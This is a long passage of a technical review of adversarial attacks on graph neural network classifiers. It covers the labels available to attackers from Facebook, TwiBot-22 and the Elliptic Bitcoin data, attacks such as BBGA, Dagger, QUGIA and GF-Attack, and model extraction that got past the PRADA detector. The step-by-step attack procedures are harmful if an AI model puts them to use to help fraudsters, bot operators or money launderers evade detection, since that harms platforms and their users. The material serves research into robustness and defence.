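A platform cannot keep its verdicts entirely secret, because it acts on them. When Facebook disables an account, the owner learns what Facebook decided, and friends may notice too. Xu and colleagues report in their conference slides that Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020.

Facebook removed most of those accounts within minutes of registration, before they became active. They would have had few links or none, so their labels are little help in working out how the platform judges an established account.

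Suspensions of established accounts are more informative and quite reliable. Over a month of live use, reviewers agreed with at least 97% of the verdicts from Deep Entity Classification. An attacker who had recorded those accounts' links before they disappeared could label them "abusive" and label everyone still on the platform "benign". These labels would be crude, but Facebook makes its own automatic labels in a similar way.

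Some labels in the "benign" half would be wrong. Xu and colleagues estimated that 3.8% of active accounts were abusive and had escaped every detection system. Facebook also sometimes delays acting on a sample of detected accounts to check that the predicted abuse happens. An attacker therefore can't be sure that the platform considers a surviving account harmless.

Appeals reveal a better label. When a user appeals, a human reviewer checks the account and accepts or rejects the appeal, and the result goes into the training data. A fraudster who appeals for his own fake account therefore gets an expensive human label for free, and has good reason to think the next version of the model will train on that account. This works only for accounts he controls, and it draws a reviewer's attention to them. He already knew they were fake, so he learns from the label only how the platform classified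 them.

### Bot labels made by outsiders

Twitter does not share its verdicts, so researchers have made their own labels. In the largest such effort, *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) collected a million Twitter accounts and asked experts to label only 1,000 of them as bots or humans. The experts were 17 researchers from their own group. Five of them judged each account, and the majority vote determined its label.

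The other 999,000 labels came from a chain of automatic steps:

1. Eight hand-written rules, based on things like spam keywords and verified status, each gave an opinion on the accounts.
2. Seven classifiers, trained on 800 of the expert labels, did the same. Feng and colleagues threw out the 40% of each classifier's predictions that were least certain.
3. A program called Snorkel weighed these noisy opinions against each other and produced a probability for each account.
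4. A final neural network trained on those probabilities and assigned the published labels.

The resulting labels were correct for 181 of the 200 expert-labelled accounts held back for testing, an accuracy of 90.5%. The standard for TwiBot-20, the previous dataset in the series, was 80%.

The accuracy figure alone is also weak evidence that the labels identify bots well. In the finished dataset, 86% of accounts are labeled "human". If the expert sample has a similar mix, labeling every account human would have scored about 86%.

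Three of the seven classifiers in step 2 were GNNs, so the "ground-truth" labels in TwiBot-22 are partly predictions from the same kind of model that researchers later test with them.

Access to labels also varies by dataset. Anyone can download TwiBot-22, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that bot operators might use it to design bots that are harder to catch. Getting the full labels of TwiBot-20 requires an application. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) uses a public sample of 100 unlabeled accounts because the application would have taken longer than the project allowed.

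The more serious problem for an attacker is that public bot labels may correspond poorly to the platform's own. Hays and colleagues examined the datasets that bot researchers use most. In one of them, a single yes/no question about an account separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. At least two questions did this, and one worked because the human accounts came from a project on natural disasters and had all tweeted the word "earthquake".

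Hays and colleagues also found that models trained on one dataset did badly on others. A surrogate trained on these labels may end up modeling how one research group collected its accounts, which is little help in attacking Twitter.

### Bitcoin, where the ledger is public

Anyone can see Bitcoin's transaction graph, because the public ledger records every payment. Only the identities behind the addresses are missing, and companies make a business of identifying the owners. One of these companies, Elliptic, agreed to release some of its labels. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) presented the resulting graph, which has 203,769 transactions and 234,355 flows of money between them. By 2024 people had downloaded it almost 10,000 times, according to *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024).

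A transaction counts as licit if the sender was, for example, an exchange or a miner, and as illicit if the sender was, for example, a scam or a ransomware gang. Only 2% of the transactions are labeled illicit and 21% licit. The other 77% have no label, even though the dataset was made for training classifiers.

The labels depend on investigators' judgement, helped by rules of thumb. For instance, a transaction that gathers money from many addresses saves on fees but makes its sender easier to identify. Weber and colleagues reason that a business that does this for many customers is probably legitimate, and that criminals tend to avoid it. Some labels may partly reflect this rule, and the number of addresses is also one of the classifier's input features.

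Outsiders cannot check the labels because Elliptic did not publish the list of real-world entities from which they derive (Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues, 2026, *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*).

Elliptic also replaced the transactions' real identifiers with arbitrary numbers, rescaled the features, and kept their meanings secret as its intellectual property. These protections failed because the same facts were in the public ledger. Someone worked out which features were the amount, the fee and a few other basic quantities, matched them to the ledger, and posted the real identifiers of 99.5% of the transactions online.

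Šafář and colleagues identified the rest and recovered the meaning of 151 of the 166 features. They did not publish their own list because Elliptic's licence forbids sharing modified versions of the dataset. A criminal is unlikely to follow that licence, and most of the list is already public. An attacker can therefore attach Elliptic's labels to about 46,000 real Bitcoin transactions.

Other labels are available too. *Bitcoin research with a transaction graph dataset* (Schnoering and Vazirgiannis, 2025) provides a graph of 252 million nodes, with the type of owner for 34,000 of them, and a separate set of 100,000 labelled addresses. Government sanctions add a few more labels by naming specific Bitcoin addresses. In Elliptic's scheme, a transaction inherits its label from the address that paid for it, so anyone who knows that an address is illicit can label every payment it made.

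Even so, Elliptic labelled only about one in 28,000 of the more than 1.3 billion Bitcoin transactions made by January 2026. Its labels are also old, covering 2016 and 2017. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) tested how well such labels predict later ones, using an extension of the dataset that labels addresses instead of transactions.

Liang and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged addresses that are illicit with the share of illicit addresses that the model flags, and has a maximum of 1. A standard classifier had scored 0.846, but its features summarised each address's whole history, including events after the moment of prediction, and the test ignored the order of events. When they allowed only information available at the time, the score fell to 0.291.

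The lower figure is the better guide for an attack on a system that is screening payments today. An attacker who only wants to classify old addresses can use hindsight freely, so the higher figure still has some meaning in that case.

### Citation networks and the unnoticed assumption

Some labels are public. Anyone can find out the topic of a scientific paper by reading it. Twitter's API used to return each account's self-written description and location, so an attacker targeting a model that predicts where users live could have read many of the labels from their profiles, although such labels can be false or missing.

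The standard test graphs in this field, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, are of this public kind. They are citation networks with a class for every node. *Evaluating Loss Functions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses both Cora and Elliptic, where most transactions have no label.

The Cora file includes the class of every node, even those whose labels Kipf and Welling held back from training, so a researcher who wants to simulate an attacker without labels has to hide them on purpose. DICE needs the true class of every node. That is far too much to assume of a real attacker, but on Cora the attack takes only a few lines of code.

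This probably helps explain why so many "black-box" attacks need labels and why their designers say little about it. Researchers first tested Nettack, Metattack and RL-S2V on citation networks, where the data included the true classes. They did consider what the attacker should know, but with those datasets they didn't have to ask where a real attacker would get the training labels.

### The graph and the features are often hidden too

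The restricted black-box setting assumes that an attacker can easily get the whole graph and all the features. This is true for a citation network or Bitcoin but doubtful for a social platform.

Deep Entity Classification uses information that other users can't see, namely which accounts share a device and which registered from the same internet address. It also uses friendships and group memberships, which users can often hide. Sharma and colleagues are somewhat more careful than Chang and colleagues about what an attacker can access, since they let the attacker change edges only among a limited set of accounts, such as colluding bots or people with public profiles. But their attack still assumes the attacker knows the graph around the target.

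TwiBot-22 shows roughly what an outsider could collect when Twitter's data was relatively open. Feng and colleagues spent almost two months on the work. At each step, they retrieved up to 1,000 followers of an account and kept only six neighbours, and they left out private accounts. The graph has about 3.7 million follow links for a million users, or fewer than four per user, while real accounts often have hundreds. A GNN inside Twitter would average over neighbours that are missing from this dataset.

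| System | Labels an outsider can get | Graph | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation networks | All | Public | Public |
| Bitcoin | Very few, many of them old | Public | Mostly computable from the ledger |
| Twitter bot detection | Researchers' own, mostly automatic | Samples | Public profiles and posts |
| Facebook abuse detection | Suspensions, and verdicts on one's own accounts | What users leave public | Largely hidden |

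It is thus fair to assume that someone attacking a Bitcoin classifier has the full graph and features but hardly any labels. This assumption fits Facebook much less well, because whatever hides the labels from outsiders there tends to hide most of the features too.

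## Replacing true labels with guesses or with the victim's answers

With so few labels, someone attacking a Bitcoin classifier can't run Nettack or Metattack as published, because both train a surrogate model on true labels. The attacker can try to guess the missing labels from the graph and the features, or can query the victim model and use its predictions as labels.

### Groups without names

Spectral clustering is a standard way to divide a graph into groups. To find two groups, it gives each node $v$ a number $x_v$ and makes this sum as small as possible:

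$$\sum_{\text{edges } (u,v)} (x_u - x_v)^2$$

Linked nodes therefore get similar numbers. The numbers must also add up to zero and have a fixed overall size, because otherwise every node would get the same number. In the six-node graph, nodes 1 to 6 get 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1, scaled so that the largest is 1. The nodes in the first triangle have positive numbers, and those in the second have negative numbers. Nodes 3 and 4, at the two ends of the bridge, have the numbers closest to zero.

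Reversing every sign gives an equally good solution. Clustering thus finds the two triangles but cannot tell which of them is class A.

This makes no difference to the attack on node 3. The attacker knows that node 3 belongs with nodes 1 and 2 and not with nodes 4, 5 and 6, which is enough to choose the same three changes as before: removing edges 3–1 and 3–2, and adding 3–5. It also makes no difference to an attack that uses a surrogate. If the attacker swaps two class names throughout the training data, training gives the same model with two columns of its weights swapped, and every candidate edge keeps its score.

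The clusters' names matter when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. With two classes, there is only one possible wrong answer, but with Cora's seven topics, an attacker who wants the model to assign a paper to a specific topic has to know which cluster corresponds to that topic. Likewise, the fraudsters in the credit-scoring example want links to users with high credit, but clustering might separate users by credit level without showing which group has the high scores. Knowing one user's credit would settle that, provided the clusters are right.

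### BBGA, step by step

Zhan and Pei based their Black-Box Gradient Attack (BBGA) on this idea. The attacker sees the graph and the features, but not the true labels or the victim's parameters, training set or answers. The goal is to lower accuracy over the whole graph, so the attacker needs no class names.

1. Divide the nodes by spectral clustering and treat each node's cluster as its class. These are the pseudo-labels. A standard score that rewards compact, well-separated clusters selects the settings, and it needs no true labels either.
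2. Train the same simplified GCN that Nettack uses on the pseudo-labels of a random set of nodes. Zhan and Pei chose the simple model because the pseudo-labels are too rough to justify a more exact one.
3. Split the nodes into k partitions (the experiments used five). For each partition, train a fresh surrogate on that partition alone, have it predict classes for all the other nodes, and use those predictions to give every pair of nodes a score from Metattack's meta-gradient.
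4. Combine the k scores of each pair. If they disagree too much, set the pair's total to zero. Otherwise add them up.
5. Add or remove the edge with the highest total, and go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

In symbols, with $S^i(u,v)$ for the score from partition $i$, the total in step 4 is

$$S(u,v) = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{k} S^i(u,v) & \text{if } \sigma_{uv} < \tilde{\sigma} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

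where $\sigma_{uv}$ is the standard deviation of the pair's k scores and $\tilde{\sigma}$ is the median of these deviations over all pairs. The rule thus discards about half of the pairs at every step.

BBGA uses five partitions because the attacker does not know which nodes the victim will train on. An edge that looks harmful in all five should do harm whichever nodes the victim uses. In Zhan and Pei's test on Cora, BBGA's changes, unlike Metattack's, did not cluster around the training nodes. The attack became weaker when they used one random partition per step instead of all five.

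BBGA also never links two nodes whose features overlap too little, which for papers means that they have almost no words in common. A well-known defence deletes such links before training, so those changes would be wasted.

This takes a lot of computation. Changing 20% of the edges in Cora means making about 1,000 changes, and each one requires training five surrogates for 100 steps and scoring every pair of nodes.

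### How well it worked

Zhan and Pei compared BBGA with three attacks that also had no true labels: Metattack with pseudo-labels and a single partition for training, DICE with pseudo-labels, and random edge additions. All of them had to obey the rule about features. Before each of ten runs, the researchers drew a new training set for the victim. The table gives the share of nodes that a GCN then misclassified:

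| Network | Edges changed | BBGA | Metattack, pseudo-labels | DICE, pseudo-labels | Random additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 20% | 23.9% | 22.6% | 21.4% | 21.3% |
| Cora | 80% | 37.1% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 32.7% |
| Citeseer | 20% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 27.3% |
| Citeseer | 80% | 39.5% | 36.7% | 37.2% | 33.7% |
| Cora-ML | 20% | 30.3% | 28.1% | 25.8% | 24.8% |
| Cora-ML | 80% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 55.8% | 47.7% |

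BBGA came first in every row, so an attacker with no true labels can do better than random changes. But the advantage is small at the lower budget of 20%. On Cora, a thousand chosen changes raised the error rate by only 2.6 percentage points more than a thousand random additions. Even 20% is a very large budget, since Zügner and Günnemann's main comparison changed 5% of the edges. A platform would almost certainly notice changes equal to 80% of its links.

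DICE with pseudo-labels did barely better than random additions at 20%. This may be because most random pairs in a network with seven classes belong to different classes, so random additions already do roughly what DICE does by design. The small difference therefore doesn't show that the clusters were useless.

Zhan and Pei do not report how well their clusters match the true classes. If the match was poor, better clustering might make BBGA much stronger. Otherwise, BBGA's weakness has another cause, perhaps the rule about features or the need to spread the changes over the whole graph.

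### When links reveal the groups

Whether clustering can recover the classes at all depends on how strongly the links follow them. The stochastic block model, a standard model of random networks, makes this precise. In the two-group version, n nodes are split equally, and each pair is linked with probability a/n if both nodes are in the same group and b/n otherwise. A node then has about a/2 neighbours in its own group and b/2 in the other. The task is to recover the groups from the links alone.

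For large n, an algorithm can do better than guessing only if

$$(a-b)^2 > 2(a+b)$$

Physicists conjectured this threshold in 2011, and mathematicians had proved it by 2014. If a = 5 and b = 1, the left side is 16 and the right side is 12, so detection is possible. If a = 4 and b = 2, the left side is 4 and the right side is 12, so no algorithm can find the groups from the links, even though two thirds of the links join nodes in the same group.

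Dividing both sides by 4 gives $((a-b)/2)^2 > (a+b)/2$, which means the signal has to be larger than the noise. The left side is the square of the average difference between the number of neighbours a node has in its own group and the number it has in the other. The right side is the average number of neighbours, which is also roughly the variance of that number from node to node.

Writing d for the average number of neighbours and h for the share of links within groups turns the same condition into

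$$d\,(2h-1)^2 > 1$$

Both examples have d = 3, so the left side is 1.33 when h = 5/6 and 0.33 when h = 2/3. More links can compensate for weaker homophily, but at h = 2/3 nodes would need more than nine neighbours on average before anyone could detect the groups.

*Dagger* (Song, Jia and Palanisamy, 2026) reports an average of 3.9 neighbours per node on Cora and a homophily of 83%, for which the formula gives about 1.7. On Computer, a network of Amazon products that customers bought together, nodes have an average of 36 neighbours and a homophily of 79%, which gives almost 12. The formula is only a rough guide here because these networks have seven and ten classes instead of two, but it suggests that an attacker could find groups in both, by a much larger margin in Computer.

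Just above the threshold, the attacker would do better than a coin toss but still put many nodes in the wrong group. The model also assumes that the hidden groups are the only structure in the network. On a social platform, the densest groups might be countries or schools, and an attacker looking for accounts the platform considers fraudulent would find those groups instead.

### What features add, and what low homophily takes away

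Features can make up for links that say too little. In an extension of the block model, each node also has noisy features that depend on its group, and the two kinds of evidence simply add up. Detection requires

$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{2(a+b)} + s > 1$$

where s measures how clearly the features separate the groups. With a = 4 and b = 2, the links contribute 1/3, so the features have to contribute more than 2/3. In the six-node graph the features are perfect, and the attacker could ignore the links entirely. BBGA's clustering takes both the graph and the features as input, though Zhan and Pei do not explain how it combines them.

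If half of all links stay within groups and half cross between them, h is 1/2 and the links contribute nothing, so the attacker has only the features.

When homophily is even lower, the links can still reveal the groups. A network with a = 1 and b = 5 passes the threshold as easily as one with a = 5 and b = 1, because the difference between a and b is squared. But a method that looks for densely linked groups will miss them, because each group's members now link mostly to nodes outside the group. The attacker's rule of cutting links inside a group and adding links to the outside also fails in such a network. It makes a node look more typical of its class, so it may help the victim model.

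### Pseudo-labels that still depend on true labels

A paper may mention "pseudo-labels" even if its attacker also uses true labels. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) exploits "unlearning" methods, which adjust a model's weights to approximate the result of retraining it without the deleted data. Researchers developed these methods because privacy laws let people demand the deletion of their data, and retraining a model after every request takes a lot of computation. The attacker first adds fake accounts that do little harm while the model trains, then ruins the model by asking the operator to delete them, which triggers the adjustment.

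To design the fake accounts, the attacker needs to estimate how well the victim will perform on unlabelled nodes after the deletion. The attacker doesn't know those nodes' classes, so it uses a surrogate's predictions as pseudo-labels. But the attacker also has to simulate the unlearning. The formula for this step is meant to preserve the surrogate's performance on the remaining training nodes while lowering it on the deleted ones, with both measured against the nodes' labels. The attacker chose the fake accounts' labels, but the others are true labels, and in these experiments 90% of the original nodes were training nodes.

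The attack therefore replaces true labels only for the last 10%, much as Metattack does in its outer loss. Zhang and colleagues list "label scarcity" among the problems they solve. This is accurate for the unlabelled nodes, but readers could easily mistake it for a broader claim.

The researchers added fake nodes equal to 5% of the network, each with five links. Deleting these nodes with an unlearning method called GIF cut a GCN's accuracy from 73.8% to 20.7% on Citeseer and from 81.6% to 61.0% on Cora. Ordinary deletions, with no attack, lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on either network.

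Optimising the attack didn't always add much damage, however. With a cruder unlearning method on Cora, deleting randomly generated fake nodes lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 51.7%, while the optimised attack lowered it from 82.6% to 47.9%. An attacker facing that method would therefore hardly need labels of any kind.

### Labels from text

If nodes carry text, the attacker can get classes from the text instead of from clusters. Classifying every document by hand is slow, but a model can do it given only the class names, without labelled examples.

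GraphCLIP is a graph foundation model, which means it trains on many graphs and then handles new ones without further training. It turns a node and its surroundings into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A separate language model turns a short description of each class, such as "a paper about deep learning", into an embedding of the same kind. GraphCLIP then gives the node the class whose embedding is most similar to the node's.

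*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested GraphCLIP on seven graphs that were not in its training data. GraphCLIP correctly classified 65% of the papers in Cora and 70% of the Wikipedia articles in a network about computer science. Its lowest score was 53%, on a set of history books with 12 categories. These results are far better than chance, and GraphCLIP needed no labels from the graphs it was tested on.

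GraphCLIP has 128 million trainable parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026, so a current general-purpose language model would probably do better at the same task. But any model is limited by the information in the text, and a platform's record may differ from what the text suggests, as Facebook's interest categories did for many users.

A language model can assign each node a class name from its text, but it must be given the possible names first. Clustering groups nodes without needing class names, but it doesn't name the groups. An attacker could combine the two, for example by having a language model read a few documents from each cluster to identify what the cluster contains. Neither approach helps much with Bitcoin transactions, which have no text, or with fraud, because fraudsters don't identify themselves as fraudsters.

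### Why the victim's answers can be better than the truth

All of these guesses are estimates of the true classes. But an evasion attack succeeds when the victim's answer changes, so the true classes are useful only as far as they predict that answer.

Suppose the classifier in the six-node example requires a score above 0.4 for class A, instead of above 0. It still classifies all six nodes correctly. An attacker who knows the true classes but assumes a cut-off of 0 will make three changes to push node 3's score below 0. An attacker who can query the classifier can stop after one change, because adding the edge 3–5 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.2 and the next query returns class B for node 3.

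The victim's answers are less useful in a poisoning attack, because what the victim learns next depends on the labels in its training set. An attacker can use the current model's answers in place of those labels, but those answers include the model's mistakes.

### Attacks that learn only the class

The least a victim can return is the name of a class without any confidence score, which researchers call a hard label. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, showed that hard labels are enough to attack models that classify whole graphs, unlike the node classifiers discussed so far. A graph might represent a molecule, or a program that a detector labels as malware or harmless.

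The attack starts with a blunt change and refines it:

1. Divide the graph into clusters. Flip random edges inside one cluster (adding them where there are none, removing them where they exist), ask the victim for the class, and repeat. If no cluster works, try the links between two clusters, and finally the whole graph. Keep the smallest change that alters the answer.
2. Somewhere between the original graph and the changed one, the answer switches. Find that point by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range.
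3. Adjust the mix of edges slightly at random, and use one query to check whether the new mix reaches the switching point at a lower cost. Average the results of 100 such tests, move in the direction they favour, and repeat.

The third step saves the most queries. Measuring the cost of each new mix would take a whole search like the one in step 2, but the attacker only needs to know whether the cost went up or down, which takes a single yes-or-no answer.

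The attack used an average of 1,621 to 1,822 queries per graph across the three datasets. With the largest budget, it changed the predicted class of 92% of the graphs in the COIL dataset, compared with 9% for a random attack using the same number of queries. Successful attacks altered about four edges per graph, in graphs that have 54 edges on average.

The results on molecules are less impressive than they first appear because Mu and colleagues define the budget as a share of all possible edges, which far outnumber the real edges in a sparse graph. At the largest budget, the attack made 14 changes on average to molecules with about 32 edges, and it is doubtful whether the result is still meaningfully the same molecule.

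The procedure does not require the true class. It compares the victim's answer with the graph's label, but the experiments used only correctly classified graphs, so the label was the same as the victim's first answer. To force a particular class, the attacker would continue until the victim returned that class, rather than stopping at any change, and would get the class's name from the victim's answers.

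### Queries and fake nodes

*Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on node classifiers that forces a chosen class on a chosen node by attaching one fake node to it. The attacker starts with a fake node that has no features and adds them one at a time (in a citation network, one word at a time). A program picks each feature, learning by trial and error from the victim's responses to queries.

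That program needs a description of the class it targets. Chen and colleagues get one by grouping all the nodes in the graph by the victim's answers and summarising each group. Unlike the groups produced by clustering, these already have class names. However, the attacker needs an answer for every node before the attack begins.

QUGIA, the attack in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also needs no surrogate, but it still uses some labels. It links each fake node to a target and some of the target's neighbours. The fake node begins as a copy of the target, which makes it inconspicuous. The attacker then changes a fixed number of the fake node's features, queries the victim, and keeps the change if it helped, gradually learning which features are worth changing.

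To identify which changes helped, QUGIA compares the victim's score for the node's class with its highest score for any other class, so the algorithm takes the nodes' labels as input. As with RL-S2V, an attacker could use the victim's original predictions instead, and the attack would then need only queries. Those queries would have to return scores, because a class name alone would not show whether a small change had moved the node closer to the boundary.

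With fake nodes equal to 5% of the network, QUGIA reduced the average accuracy of three undefended models on Cora to 0.815, while the best competing attack reduced it to 0.898. These figures are presumably relative to the accuracy before the attack, because some weak attacks in the comparison leave 0.99, far above what such models usually achieve on Cora. The main text doesn't give the number of queries, so it is hard to judge how practical the attack would be.

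### Copying the victim

An attacker who has to query the victim about every small change may need thousands of answers for each target. Alternatively, the attacker can use one set of queries to train a copy of the victim, then test changes on the copy without further queries. The copy is a surrogate like Nettack's, but it is trained on the victim's answers instead of true labels.

Dagger, the attack that Song and colleagues published in September 2026, makes such a copy when the attacker has only 5% of the nodes in the victim's training graph, knows only the links among those nodes, and receives only hard labels. The 5% amounts to 135 queries on Cora and 687 on Computer. By coincidence, 135 is close to the number of true labels that Kipf and Welling used to train their GCN on Cora.

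The restriction on links causes most of the difficulty. Two randomly chosen papers seldom cite each other, so many nodes in a 5% sample have no neighbours left. The victim's answers about these isolated nodes are less accurate and are biased towards the common classes. For one victim model on Cora, one of the seven classes never appeared among the answers and another appeared once.

Dagger deals with this in two phases. In the first, the copy classifies each node from its features before sharing information along any links, so an isolated node still gets a sensible result. The copy also trains on artificial mixtures of nodes with different answers, which fill gaps between the few real examples. In the second phase, the attacker freezes most of the copy and retrains its last layer, giving rare classes as much weight as common ones.

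A copy can be judged by how often it is right or by how often it agrees with the victim. Agreement, called fidelity, counts shared mistakes as successes and is the better measure for someone planning an evasion attack. Dagger's copies agreed with the victim on 74% to 76% of unseen nodes on Cora and on 73% to 89% on Computer, depending on the victim's design. An earlier method that used 8,401 queries on Computer did worse against all four designs.

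Song and colleagues found that agreement was lower than the overall figures on nodes where the victim was nearly undecided between two classes. On Cora, it was only 33% to 42%. These nodes' classes are the easiest to change, so the copy is least reliable where an attacker would most like to use it. Song and colleagues mention attacks on the victim as one use for a stolen model, but their main experiments measure the copy, not the success of attacks built on it.

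Song and colleagues tested whether a defender would notice the theft. A detector called PRADA looks for unusual patterns in a customer's queries and adds noise to the answers when it finds them. In a test with a GCN on Cora, it lowered the copy's fidelity only from 73.7% to 72.5%. They suggest that PRADA detected the attack too late, after the attacker had collected enough good answers.

### Copying from embeddings

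Some services return embeddings instead of classes. An embedding gives the attacker more information because it contains hundreds of numbers. Xu and colleagues copied GraphCLIP by training a small model to produce the same embeddings for the same nodes. GraphCLIP's other half is a public language model, so the attacker only has to copy the part that processes graphs. The copying uses no classes, true or predicted. The attacker adds class descriptions afterwards, as an ordinary GraphCLIP user would.

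With unlimited queries, one of the copies came within 0.15 percentage points of GraphCLIP's average accuracy, after less than three minutes of training. GraphCLIP itself had taken 56 hours. With few queries, it mattered a great deal which nodes the attacker asked about. The next table shows how often a copy agreed with GraphCLIP, averaged over three unseen networks of papers and articles:

| Queries | Nodes from a large network of arXiv papers | Nodes from PubMed |
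|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83% | 64% |
| 250 | 79% | 63% |
| 100 | 73% | 51% |

A hundred queries about arXiv papers produced a better copy of the victim model than a thousand queries about PubMed's medical papers. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the test networks being more similar to the arXiv network. An attacker who can make only a few queries should therefore ask about nodes similar to the eventual targets.

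### Where there is nothing to query

The numbers of queries look modest, but they do not all buy the same thing:

| Attack | The victim returns | Queries | What they pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | A class | 1,621 to 1,822 on average | One changed graph |
| Liu and colleagues, QUGIA | A score for each class | Not stated in the main text | Fake nodes against many targets |
| Song and colleagues, Dagger | A class | 135 (Cora), 687 (Computer) | A reusable copy |
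| Xu and colleagues | An embedding | 100 to 1,000 in the limited tests | A reusable copy |

All four assume the attacker can submit a graph and get an answer. This is realistic when a company sells access to its model or when the attacker can run the software at home. A malware author, for instance, can test many versions of a program against a detector before releasing one.

A platform that classifies its own users doesn't answer such queries. Facebook's system for detecting abusive accounts works on Facebook's graph, so an attacker who wants to know how it would classify an account with one more friend has to actually add the friend. If Facebook responds, it suspends the account, and the attacker loses it. Facebook sometimes delays its response, so an account that is still active hasn't necessarily passed. Running 1,600 such experiments per target is impractical.

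Interest categories were easier to observe. The page that Pew's volunteers opened in 2018 showed each user's own categories, so an attacker with a few fake accounts could have used it as a rough query interface, changing the accounts' links and checking whether their categories changed. This would have been slow and limited to the attacker's own accounts.

Querying a company's Bitcoin payment classifier means sending a real payment. If the classifier flags it, the money doesn't arrive, and the sender may not get it back. The risk of losing the money rules out queries for a criminal, who also has few recent labels and can't be sure that clusters in the ledger match what the company classifies as illicit. The remaining option is to choose changes to the graph without assigning a class to any node.

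## Attacks computed from the graph's spectrum and random walks

All GNNs spread information along edges. How much of one node's data reaches another depends largely on the graph, and anyone with the list of edges can work it out. An attacker can therefore try to disrupt this spread and hope that it causes wrong classifications, whatever the classes are.

### The Laplacian and its eigenvalues

The usual tool for this is the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ has each node's number of links on its diagonal. If every node $v$ gets a number $x_v$, then

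$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\text{edges } (u,v)} (x_u - x_v)^2$$

This is the sum that spectral clustering minimises. It is large if the numbers jump from neighbour to neighbour.

A pattern of numbers $x$ is an eigenvector of $L$ if multiplying it by $L$ only rescales it, so that $Lx = \lambda x$. The scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. If the squares of the numbers add up to 1, λ equals the sum above, so an eigenvalue measures how rough its pattern is. The graph's spectrum is the full list of eigenvalues. The smallest is always 0, which is the eigenvalue of the pattern that gives every node the same number. The second-smallest measures how well connected the graph is. It is 0 if the graph is in two separate pieces, and close to 0 if only a few edges join two large groups.

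In the six-node graph, the second-smallest eigenvalue is (5 − √17)/2, or about 0.44, and its pattern is the one that separated the triangles earlier: 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1. Adding the edge 2–5 raises the eigenvalue to 1. Adding 3–5 raises it only to 0.76. Nodes 2 and 5 are at opposite ends of the pattern, while node 3 is nearer the middle, and a new edge adds $(x_u - x_v)^2$ to the sum. An attacker who wants to raise this eigenvalue will thus link nodes with very different numbers, which usually means nodes from different groups. The attacker doesn't need to know what the groups are. (Both triangles are already complete, so every missing edge in this graph runs between them. In a larger graph there would also be missing edges inside the groups, and adding those would barely change the sum.)

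The attacker can quickly estimate the new eigenvalue from the same sum by keeping the old pattern and adding the term for the new edge. For edge 2–5, this term is $(1-(-1))^2 = 4$. Dividing it by 4.63, the sum of the squared numbers, gives an increase of 0.86 and a predicted eigenvalue of 1.30. The true value is only 1, because the pattern adjusts to the new edge. In a graph with thousands of edges, a single edge usually changes the pattern much less.

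Attacks on GNNs mostly use the normalised Laplacian, $I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) explains that this version removes the effect of some nodes having many more links than others. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2.

### GF-Attack: a GNN as a filter

*A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (Chang, Rong et al., 2019) introduced GF-Attack, which treats a GNN as a filter, like one that turns down the high notes in a recording. The model filters the signal, which is the node features, through the graph and then multiplies the result by its learned weights. Only the weights depend on labels, so the attacker targets the filter.

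For a GCN with K layers and no ReLU, the filter multiplies each pattern in the features by $(2-\lambda)^K$, where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue in the normalised Laplacian. In the six-node graph, these eigenvalues are about 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63, so two layers multiply the patterns by about 4, 3.2, 0.69, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.14. The two smooth patterns, one of which is the contrast between the triangles, dominate the output, and the rough patterns nearly disappear.

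This suggests a way to measure damage without labels. In a well-trained model, a small number T of patterns should account for most of the output. Chang and colleagues therefore measure how much is left over after the T strongest patterns, and the attacker tries to make this remainder as large as possible. The remainder is awkward to optimise directly, so they maximise an upper bound on it:

$$\sum_{i=T+1}^{n} (2-\lambda'_i)^{2K} \cdot \sum_{i=T+1}^{n} \lVert u_i^\top X \rVert^2$$

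Here the $\lambda'_i$ are the eigenvalues after the attack, from smallest to largest, $u_i$ is the pattern that belongs to the i-th eigenvalue, and $X$ holds the features. The first factor measures how strongly the filter lets the rough patterns through. The second measures how much of the features lies along those patterns. (The original formula uses the eigenvalues of the normalised adjacency matrix, which equal 1 − λ. The "smallest eigenvalues" in the paper are therefore the largest ones of the Laplacian. The experiments used 128 of them.)

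The attack on a target node then takes four steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalues and patterns of the clean graph once.
2. List every possible change to the target's own links.
3. Estimate the new eigenvalues for each change. For a new edge between nodes i and j, the estimate is $\lambda' \approx \lambda + (u_i-u_j)^2 - \lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)$, with the pattern scaled so that the squares, each weighted by the node's number of links, add up to 1. For a removal, the two added terms change sign.
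4. Make the changes with the highest scores, up to the budget.

GF-Attack uses the target only in step 2. The score describes the whole graph, so the attack picks the link at the target that most disturbs the filter overall.

The features may matter less than the formula suggests. In the extended version of the paper, Chang and colleagues take the patterns in the second factor from the clean graph, so the factor is the same for every candidate edge and can't affect which one the attack chooses. An attacker who follows that formula could rank the candidate edges from the links alone.

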